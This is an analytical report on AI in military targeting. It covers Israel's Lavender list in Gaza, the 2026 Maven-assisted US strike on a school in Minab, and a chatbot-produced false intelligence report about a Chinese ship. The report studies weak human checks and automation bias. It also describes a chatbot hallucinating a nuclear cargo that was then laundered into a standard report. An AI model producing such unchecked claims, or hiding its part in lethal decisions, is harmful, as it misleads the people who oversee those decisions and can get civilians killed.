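| IDF | Independent examination by an analyst, then an officer's approval | Official description of the rules |
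| +972 Magazine | Confirming that the target is male, in about 20 seconds | Several officers on the check, one on its length |
| The Washington Post | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence, cut to one at the start of the war | Two people |
| The Washington Post | At certain times, only confirming that the target is male | One person |
| The Washington Post | In some cases in the Gaza division, no corroboration at all | One soldier |

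The Washington Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. In a footnote to their 2026 study of West Point cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the first reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They probably have the Post's range in mind, since the only source they cite there is Dwoskin's investigation.

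Dwoskin's reporting supports them only in part. It shows that 20-second checks were not the rule everywhere. But the range of checking times covers buildings as well as people, so the five-hour cases may all have been tunnels. In the same investigation, one person describes checking only that the target was male, and a soldier describes no corroboration at all. Checks probably varied a great deal between units and from week to week, and B. probably described his own work accurately. One of Dwoskin's sources thought it acceptable in wartime to halve the intelligence work that followed a Lavender result, and objected only that "they sometimes cut all the work".

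Lack of staff explains less of the haste than one might expect. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 37,000 hours at an hour each. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each had worked 12 hours a day on nothing else, they could have spent an hour on every name in a little over ten days. It would have taken longer in practice because they had other work, including Gospel's recommendations. Still, if bombing junior militants could have waited a few weeks, there would have been time to check each name properly. B. instead described superiors shouting for more targets.

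### What the 90% figure covers

If Lavender was right about 90% of the people it marked, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 mistakes. With a sample of 300, the true rate would probably differ from 90% by only three or four percentage points at most.

The accuracy of the target list depends heavily on the score threshold. B. said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it did not have enough targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, of whom 90% are militants, so 2,000 are marked by mistake. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 60% are militants. That adds 6,800 mistakes and reduces accuracy over the whole list to 76%. The software is the same, but the 90% test result applies only to the original list, so an officer who quotes it for the longer list overstates the accuracy.

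The figure also depends on what counts as a correct answer. A source who had worked with the data scientists told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. If the analysts who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists loose target definitions and the 10% error margin among the features that expand the system's coercive power. It adds that because operators can defer to Lavender, there is little room to contest its results. It relies on earlier reporting, so it does not independently confirm the figures.

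Software also helped to estimate civilian harm. Dwoskin describes a soldier whose unit assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated the number of people from the mobile phones near a cell tower, then divided it by the district's normal population. Any building with an estimated occupancy of 25% or less got a green light, and a commander then decided whether to bomb it. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. It also applied a district's average to single buildings, so a full building would get a green light if three-quarters of the buildings in the district were empty.

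### Questioning inside Unit 8200

By several accounts, the people best placed to notice such problems had lost influence before the war. Analysts in Unit 8200 could once bypass their superiors to warn senior commanders. Three people told The Washington Post that under Sariel the unit cut Arabic language specialists, removed several leaders seen as resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. Engineering and technical staff made up 60% of the unit by October 2023, twice the share of a decade earlier.

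The loss of linguists matters because they catch errors that engineers cannot. Hamas operatives used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell calls about bombs from calls about fruit. An internal audit found that one language tool was less accurate than a human officer.

Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the daily reports did not tell senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official doubted that the people who wrote the reports knew either. A general who wanted to be stricter with machine-derived targets would have had no way to identify them.

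Two former senior military leaders told Dwoskin that the emphasis on technology had eroded the unit's "culture of warning", and that this was a significant reason Hamas surprised Israel. An experienced analyst had uncovered Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The leaders' explanation needs some caution, because Israeli intelligence also failed to anticipate the attack of October 1973, long before it used machine learning, and former leaders who lost an argument about AI have reason to blame those who won it. The episode is also not a simple case of automation bias, because the analyst did raise the alarm. The reports about linguists, dismissals and missing provenance are more specific, and matter more here because they concern whether anyone could still competently question a recommendation.

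### Command policy or drift

Kahn and colleagues think that Lavender's use reflected Israel's rules of engagement, meaning the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Much of the reporting supports this. The decision to target every member of the military wing came before Lavender was in general use. Commanders also set the limit on how many civilians a strike could kill. B. said that when this limit fell from 15 to five, attacks became very difficult, because the IDF could no longer bomb a man whose whole family was at home. The limit later rose again, and the IDF used the same software throughout.

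Limits on civilian deaths do not require AI, and the difference between 15 or 20 and the lower limits in earlier campaigns is a difference in policy. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American campaign against ISIS, said in an interview that +972 Magazine quotes that the limit there was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told Dwoskin that in 2014 Israel accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant.

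Yet the policy was possible only because the software existed. An army that finds 50 targets a year does not have to decide whether to bomb tens of thousands of junior militants at home. An officer called C. said, "Because of the system, the targets never end." Some decisions also fell to people whom nobody had clearly assigned to make them. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision.

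In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) are more worried about the systems themselves and dispute that such software merely assists people. They read the reports from Gaza as showing that it takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace the case-by-case judgement that the law on civilian harm requires. Her concern also applies to a fixed limit on civilian harm, even though people set it, because an officer who checks a number against a limit is no longer judging the individual strike.

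If the officers' accounts are accurate, commanders still decided the scale of the bombing and how many civilian deaths to accept, but the software determined whether a junior target was a militant when officers checked only that the target was male. An army that knowingly orders this has delegated the choice, so "drift" is a poor term for it. The term fits better where officers lowered thresholds on slow days or added people to the tracking list without being asked, though in those cases lower ranks, as well as the software, gained influence over the choice. An analyst at RUSI thinks the evidence suggests that AI was used more for speed than accuracy, but adds in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

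The order approving Lavender's general use after the sample test, if there was one, would help settle whether this was policy. If a senior commander signed it knowing the error rate and the definition of a militant on which that rate was based, the case for policy is strong. If he thought analysts were still examining every name, he had lost control of the choice without noticing. A log of changes to the threshold would also help, by showing who lowered it each time and whether an order came first.

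The analysts' rejection rate would be less useful without the error rate, because a low rejection rate could mean either that the system was good or that analysts approved its nominations without checking them. If Lavender was wrong about ten people in a hundred and analysts rejected one in a hundred, they caught at most a tenth of the mistakes. Investigators could also compare the time spent checking nominations from Lavender with the time spent checking nominations from human analysts, for targets of the same rank in the same weeks. Twenty seconds for both would suggest that the command had decided junior targets did not merit a check. If human nominations got an hour and Lavender's got 20 seconds, the difference would reflect how far officers trusted the machine, and investigators would then need to know whether anyone had ordered them to trust it.

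## The strike on a school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had the site on its target list as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guard), the most powerful force in Iran's military. The land had once been part of a Guard base, but the building had been a school for about a decade.

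The mistake at Minab is plainer than any in Gaza, where people still argue about who counted as a militant, but it is unclear how it got past everyone who handled the target. The Pentagon has investigated but has not published its findings. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, who described it to Bloomberg for an article that the Los Angeles Times also ran, as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. Three unnamed sources gave CNN another account. The two accounts agree on most points but leave different impressions of whether anybody received a warning.

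### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders and staffs, who use it to choose targets and coordinate operations. Before a strike, a target passes through a series of people that the military calls the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts describe the site, imagery specialists study photographs of it, planners known as targeteers work out how to attack it, lawyers review the plan, a commander approves it and a crew launches the weapon. Maven is now used after the first intelligence reports and before the later reviews.

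Maven mainly saves staff time. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how well each one served the aims of the operation. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The American version of Maven runs partly on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

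Early reports, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, credited Maven and Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. "Suggesting" could mean finding a new site in photographs or moving an existing entry up a list. At Minab it probably meant moving an existing entry up. The site was already in a military database as a Guard facility, staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, and it came out among the targets recommended for the first day.

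US Central Command, which conducted the strike, had no time to spare for the closer checks that saved hours can allow. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which cites Bloomberg, its staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 targets in the few days they had, work that once took weeks or months.

### A wrong entry and a lost note

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The building work appears to have been complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong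 online presence*, a Reuters report in The Business Standard.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst wrote a note about the changes, but it went into a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so it never reached the people who built the strike list. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so outdated data was a problem before Maven became central to targeting.

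NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* recounts a New York Times finding that targeting officials also relied on seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is odd, because the wall, the entrances and the painted playground were all in place by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Perhaps the imagery was somewhat older than reported, or too coarse to show a playground. Or perhaps the signs were visible and nobody looked for them because the entry already identified the site, in which case newer images might not have helped much.

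### From the target list to the launch

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and staff hurried to update the records of thousands of possible targets. They started with mobile targets and the sites they considered most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. According to Antena 3's Romanian summary of CNN's report, these were meant to be the targets US forces would probably strike first. Staff left fixed sites until later, and many of those records were still more than ten years old when the bombing began.

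The ordering failed at Minab because the site was a high priority for striking but a low priority for checking. Central Command wanted to cripple the Guard's navy on the first day, and the database listed the school as part of that navy. Danger to one's own forces is a sensible basis for deciding what to attack first, but a poor one for finding wrong records, because it draws attention to a missile launcher that moved last week rather than a building that changed use nine years ago.

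American doctrine provides for "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it carried out this check.

A team that works to reduce civilian harm might also have checked the site independently. The Biden administration built up such teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, and about 200 people eventually did this work across the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a handful of posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision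 to leave the team out of planning and operations.

These reviews were routine in recent years but never compulsory, and reviewers could catch an error only if someone consulted them. The reviews include mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, which can turn up a school with a website. Bloomberg found it unclear whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. Suppose the staff had five 12-hour days to go through 1,000 targets. One reviewer would have had under four minutes for each target, and a team of ten would have had 36 minutes. Four minutes is enough to compare a building with an online map if the reviewer suspects that the entry may be wrong, while 36 minutes is enough to check every building, whether or not its entry looks suspect.

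About three dozen people took part in the chain before the first missile was launched. Lawyers checked that the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the civilian harm. The commander had to confirm, among other things, that there was enough intelligence and that the force had taken adequate precautions to protect civilians, and confirmed both. The inquiry found that people all along the chain were very confident that the site was still a Guard facility.

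If each of 36 people had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing the school, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 98%. Their chances were not independent, because they worked from the same entry. A lawyer who asks whether a Guard naval facility is a lawful target will get a correct answer, but it will not apply to a school. An estimate of civilian harm will also be wrong if it assumes that the people inside are military. A headquarters that measures its checking by the number of signatures will greatly overestimate how much it has done.

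A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. Some reports instead describe the school as an accidental casualty of an attack on the base beside it. The mission's conclusion fits the officials' description of a site that staff had put on the target list and approved. The missiles worked as designed, but people were mistaken about the building.

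### The assumption that Maven checks its own data

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, in particular by expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The Los Angeles Times adds that it is not clear why they expected this. Staff who expect such warnings will treat their absence as evidence that the record is sound. This would be an error of omission, because the software may never have checked the record.

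In July, CNN's sources gave a different account, saying that alerts about old records existed but commanders set them aside. One source described the material as "obviously old info". According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarises CNN's report, the Pentagon's target-development platform marked records that staff needed to verify again. A senior officer had to approve a marked record before the target could go on the strike list. Two of the three sources said that senior commanders gave these approvals for the sake of speed, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

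Both accounts could be true, because they may concern different software and different people. The alerts CNN reported were in the platform where staff develop targets, while Bloomberg's officials were talking about Maven. If an alert disappeared once a senior officer had cleared it, anyone who later opened the record in Maven would have seen no warning. This is a guess, but it would also help to explain the expectation about Maven, since people who knew that the other platform flagged old records could easily have assumed that Maven did too. The inquiry could settle the matter by reporting whether the Maven entry for Minab showed when anyone had last verified it.

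The two accounts call for different remedies. Staff who wrongly think that the software checks its data need to learn what it does, or to see the data's date on the screen, while commanders who override a correct warning need a reason to stop. On CNN's account, the commanders rejected correct advice from the machine, but "algorithm aversion" would be the wrong name for this because they were in a hurry and had no evident distrust of the alert.

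An officer might understandably clear such alerts without checking the records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 targets carry an alert and that six of those 600 records are seriously wrong. An officer who clears them all without looking will be right 99% of the time. An alert that covers most of the list does not help anyone identify which records to worry about. But if each record took an hour to check properly, 25 analysts on each of two 12-hour shifts could check all 600. In this example, that would mean a delay of about a day, and Washington could choose when the war started.

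A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicated that the software had failed at Minab. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of tools such as Maven often comes to differ from the contract.

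Palantir's answer may well be a correct reading of the contract, but it does not settle whether the company knew what its users believed. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some of them inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep the software running. They were presumably well placed to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The company could evidently build such a check within months, so it was not foolish of staff to think one existed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that Central Command had also tightened its targeting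 procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence.

The new functions make the old assumption partly true, and reviewers may check less carefully because they know the software is checking too. Suppose ten records on a list are wrong and human reviewers would catch five of them. Software that independently catches half of the rest would reduce the remaining errors from five to two or three. But if the reviewers relax and catch only one of the ten, four or five errors would remain, about as many as before. Nobody has published how many errors the new functions miss. The software can also check only the data it can reach, so it would still miss the 2019 note unless someone has connected the tool that held it.

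### One target every 86 seconds

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or slightly less. This is the average gap between targets across a whole force, in which many ships and aircraft attack at the same time, and most of the review took place before the first launch. The figure therefore doesn't measure how long anybody had to decide whether the building in Minab was a school, and it isn't comparable to the 20-second checks in Gaza.

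The average time for review depends on other numbers:

review time per target = (number of reviewers × hours each works) ÷ number of targets

If 50 reviewers divide 1,000 targets among themselves and each work 60 hours, they can spend three hours on each target, while ten reviewers working 24 hours each can spend about 14 minutes. The strikes could come 86 seconds apart in either case, so that interval is not a measure of review time. The "several minutes" that officials mentioned for preparing lists refers to sorting proposals and matching them to the operation's aims, not to reviewing them.

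The demand for 1,000 targets affected the review because staff had to prepare that many records by a fixed date. With a list of 300, the same people could have spent more than three times as long on each target. Central Command's pace slowed after the first day. By 11 March it had hit 5,500 targets, an average of roughly 410 a day after the first day, or one every three and a half minutes.

No military emergency at the school called for speed. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, distinguished between hitting targets that appear during fighting and rushing through targets planned in advance, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The Patriot crew in 2003 had a minute to decide, with a missile possibly on its way, whereas the building at Minab could not move and its entry had been wrong for about nine years.

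### Old data, haste, staff cuts and AI

The New York Times reported an early internal finding that the misidentification was a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime" and that the technology had not caused it. Just Security described a similar preliminary result, in which officials traced the error to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency and thought an AI system was unlikely to have produced it. But officials who later spoke to Bloomberg counted overreliance on AI among the causes.

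These findings do not really conflict. The first was about whether software had mistaken a school for a base, and the later one was about whether people trusted software to catch a mistake already in the data. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, makes a related objection to the first finding, arguing that AI shapes how people process intelligence and make decisions, so human error is hard to separate from AI's influence. Blaming "human error" also protects a major supplier and the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI, while blaming "overreliance on AI" reflects less badly on commanders than saying they "ignored the warnings".

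The outdated record was a necessary cause of the strike, because nobody would have put the school forward as a Guard facility if the database entry had been correct. With more time, commanders would have had less reason to accept the alerts without scrutiny, and analysts might have reviewed the fixed sites. But more time alone might not have prevented the strike, since staff had looked at the building several times in calmer years without correcting the entry. The effect of the staff cuts is harder to judge, for the reasons already given.

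Without Maven, the wrong entry would still have been there, and a Guard naval site would still have been an attractive target. Maven did not introduce the error, unlike the AI behind a faulty report that nearly set off an American operation against a Chinese ship the same spring. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* is right that the public evidence does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. But without Maven, staff might have produced only a shorter target list, and the school might not have been on it.

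*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that the debate over whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. It argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and scale, and left fewer opportunities to verify it. The first claim is convincing, but the second blames the software too much. Software that prepares a list in minutes frees time for verification, and people in Washington and Tampa decided to use that time for more targets. As in Gaza, though, the software made that decision possible, since a slower staff could hardly have considered it.

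On present evidence, the outdated entry explains why the school was on the list, and haste best explains why it stayed there. Trust in Maven probably contributed, but the evidence for that is weaker. The officials did not say how many people expected Maven to flag old data, or whether any of them handled the Minab record. If the targeteer responsible for this site skipped a check because Maven showed no warning, AI would be a much larger part of the explanation.

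Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's original Project Maven AI programme, blames the command and the targeting profession. He said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Shanahan helped bring AI into the American military, so he has some reason to blame something other than AI. But his complaint about staffing is specific, and it fits with a database that nobody corrected for nine years.

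Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools help his staff process vast amounts of information, while humans make the final decision on what to attack and when. Nothing in the reporting on Minab contradicts him. About three dozen people handled the target and a commander approved it, which is much more human involvement than several officers described in Gaza. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI. The commander at Minab kept the authority to decide, but his decision relied on information about the building that nobody in the chain had checked recently.

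### Counting the dead

The strike came on a Saturday morning during school hours, with about 260 pupils present, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Published death tolls differ.

| Source of the count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| General prosecutor in Minab, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
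| UN fact-finding mission | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian Red Crescent | 175 | No figure reported |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the breakdown: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 female teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. This count is probably closer to the truth than the state media figure, since an Iranian official had no obvious motive to lower the number. Amnesty's total matches it but may draw on the same count, so it may not be independent confirmation. Many outlets call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but most of the pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys.

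Cooper told Congress in May that the school stood on an active Guard cruise missile base, which made the inquiry "complex", according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. Other reporting partly supports this description. An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed the school within the same walled compound as a Guard base, and another report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted a missile unit's living quarters about 165 yards away. Some of the pupils were the children of Guard officers. But the UN mission found no sign that the military used the school itself, and a target 165 yards away does not explain why two missiles hit the school and its grounds.

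### The unpublished report

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Central Command began its full investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg months later that it had been all but complete for some time. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he did not know enough, and on 14 July told Fox News that he doubted anybody would "ever be able to say what happened there". Lawmakers had demanded the findings the day before (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth what part Maven played in selecting the school, and the Pentagon declined to respond publicly because the investigation was still open.

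The UN mission, which published its conclusions first, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission is not a court, and the US government rejects its assessment.

*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon personnel in October that the report would stay unpublished at least until after the midterm elections of 3 November. On 17 November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) was still assessing the strike's legality from "available evidence". By 4 December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report or disciplined anyone. By contrast, after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 in July 1988, the Pentagon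 published Fogarty's investigation the same year, including its timings and its criticism of individual officers.

In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. One of its articles linked the cuts in civilian protection to the strike on the school. Congress was also considering defence bills that would require the Pentagon to hand over its report. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the final report to submit it to the armed services committee. The Pentagon still describes the inquiry as ongoing, though its own officials call it nearly finished, so it could delay the deadline by not declaring the report complete.

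## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship, spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had taken the report's central claim from a chatbot, then used AI again to write it up in the standard format. Officers who received the report had no obvious way to tell that the claim had come from a chatbot.

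Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Nearly everything known about it comes from their sources, four unnamed people familiar with the incident.

### From the manifest to the aircraft

US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had produced intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of what it carried. A special operations analyst gave that intelligence to a chatbot. According to Ynetnews's summary of CNN's report, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

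The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials read the report more closely and found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". A public chatbot cannot search classified databases, so the analyst either used a tool on a government network or pasted the secret intercepts into a commercial service, which would have been a serious breach in itself. A government tool seems more likely. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly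 Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* points to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted for "deep research" and for formatting documents. The analyst used AI for roughly those two tasks, but nobody has shown that the analyst used GenAI.mil.

Press accounts call the mistake a hallucination, meaning output that sounds credible but is false. That could mean the chatbot invented an item that none of its sources mentioned, or that it misread a real one. Anyone who checked the manifest would notice an invented item. A misreading would be harder to catch. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both a food factory and a uranium enrichment plant can use. Every source would be authentic, and only a person who knew the equipment would question the chatbot's conclusion. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders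 cannot tell which error occurred.

### Four sources and many headlines

Some parts of the story are better supported than others. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* report how many of CNN's sources gave each detail. The last row comes from Ynetnews.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four sources |
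| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Others among the four |
| The episode "almost started a war" | One source |
| Other AI hallucinations of this kind had occurred | One source |

Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN's requests for comment. Engadget also requested comment from the Defense Department, according to its article *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The ship's name and the exact date are not public.

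Many outlets carried the story within a day or so, but they were repeating CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) cites the same four people. Some details changed in the retelling. Ynetnews attributes the account of the boarding party to all four sources, while other outlets attribute it to two. Engadget writes that the military nearly attacked the ship, though CNN described an interception and a boarding. The New Republic says the report almost started World War III. Someone who read a dozen of these articles could easily think that a dozen newsrooms had confirmed the incident. The analyst's report caused a more serious version of this problem inside the military.

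The outline is probably right, because four people agreed on it and it includes specific steps that the Pentagon could easily deny if they were wrong. It is much less certain how close the two countries came to fighting. Perfil sensibly finds too little public evidence to judge whether a boarding would have led to a clash.

### What the standard format hid

The Polish article *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (Chip.pl, 2026) calls what happened to the claim a kind of "authority laundering". Someone who reads an answer in a chatbot's window knows its source and can discount it accordingly, but the next person receives a document in the usual form, through the usual channels, from an analyst whose job is to check such things. In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) likewise thinks the familiar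 format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, advised treating generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up (Fortune, 2024). This is decent advice for the analyst using the tool, but it is no use to an officer who reads the analyst's work without knowing that AI was involved.

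The officers who read about the Chinese ship apparently thought they were reading a colleague's assessment. The Patriot crews and the officers who checked Lavender's nominations, by contrast, knew that software was advising them. They often trusted it too much, but they could also ask how often it was wrong. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system indicated an American missile launch. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false, and he too knew that it came from a computer.

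The contrast applies mainly to the person at the screen. The record of where information came from could also be lost one level up, as it was in Unit 8200's daily reports to senior commanders.

Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias. The description fits the analyst, who accepted a machine's wrong answer and passed it on. It fits the officers who received that answer less well, because as far as they knew they were relying on a person. Training them to be wary of AI would have helped little unless they had also learned to ask whether AI was involved.

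Nobody has published the report's text, but two features may have made it even more convincing. First, it drew on both open sources and intercepts, and readers who see two kinds of source tend to assume that each supports the claim independently. In this case, the link between them may have been the chatbot's own inference. Second, AI was also used to draft the report, which removed much of the analyst's opportunity to notice that the evidence for the cargo was thin. An analyst who drafts a report by hand has to decide, sentence by sentence, what the evidence supports and how confident to sound.

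Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing much less of the data's origin. Her point also suggests a test that a commander can use without technical knowledge, which is to ask whoever wrote a report which source identifies the cargo. A careless analyst will struggle to answer, whether or not a chatbot was involved.

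Knowing how reports were produced helps a reader find the errors in them. In an invented example, an officer receives 100 standard reports. Analysts produced 80 of them in the ordinary way, and four of those (5%) are wrong. The other 20 rest on unchecked chatbot conclusions, and eight of those (40%) are wrong. The officer has time to check 20 reports thoroughly. If she knows which ones rest on a chatbot, she can check those and find eight of the 12 errors. If all 100 look alike and she picks 20 at random, she should expect to find two or three.

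Once she learns that some of the 100 reports contain unchecked AI output, she has reason to lower her trust in any one of them from 95% to 88%. That includes the reports from analysts who work in the ordinary way, even though they are as accurate as ever. In a real emergency, the extra doubt could delay action on a correct report.

### What stopped the boarding

Nobody has said publicly what prompted the closer reading. Keating writes that CNN's report does not explain how officials discovered the error. Perfil reports that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in the identification of the cargo. This is plausible, but Perfil cites CNN's investigation as its source, and other summaries of that investigation do not include this detail.

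Somebody may have been following a routine that requires a final check of the evidence before a boarding, or one officer may have found the claim odd and asked to see the evidence for it. A routine would probably catch the next false report too, while an officer's doubt depends on who is on duty. It would also help to know what the officials noticed first. If they became suspicious because they learned that a chatbot was involved, disclosing the use of AI at the start might alone have prevented the episode. If they found that the report didn't match the manifest, the decisive step was going back to the source, which they could have done without knowing anything about AI.

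Chip.pl observes that a human was in the loop throughout. A person queried the chatbot, a person sent out the report, other people prepared the operation, and people stopped it. The safeguard formally worked, but the error got through so many stages first that the earlier controls are hardly reassuring. That seems right. Scepticism prevented a boarding on false grounds, but it came late enough that luck probably played a part. A cargo ship making 15 knots takes nearly three days to cover 1,000 nautical miles, so unless this one was close to port, there was probably time to consult the manifest before any aircraft took off.

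The claim is also a poor guide to how the military handles ordinary reports. Almost any commander would want to double-check a report of nuclear components on a Chinese ship, because the operation risked a confrontation with a nuclear power. A false report about a lorry full of ammunition might get no second look. The staff also had only one ship to check, whereas the list that included the school in Minab had more than 1,000 targets.

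On the other hand, the claim matched what officers had reason to expect. The United States had gone to war vowing to keep nuclear weapons from Iran, and a ship in the region appeared to be carrying parts for one. Expectation may well have helped the report gain acceptance, as it had helped to mislead the crew of the *Vincennes*, though CNN does not report any of its sources saying so.

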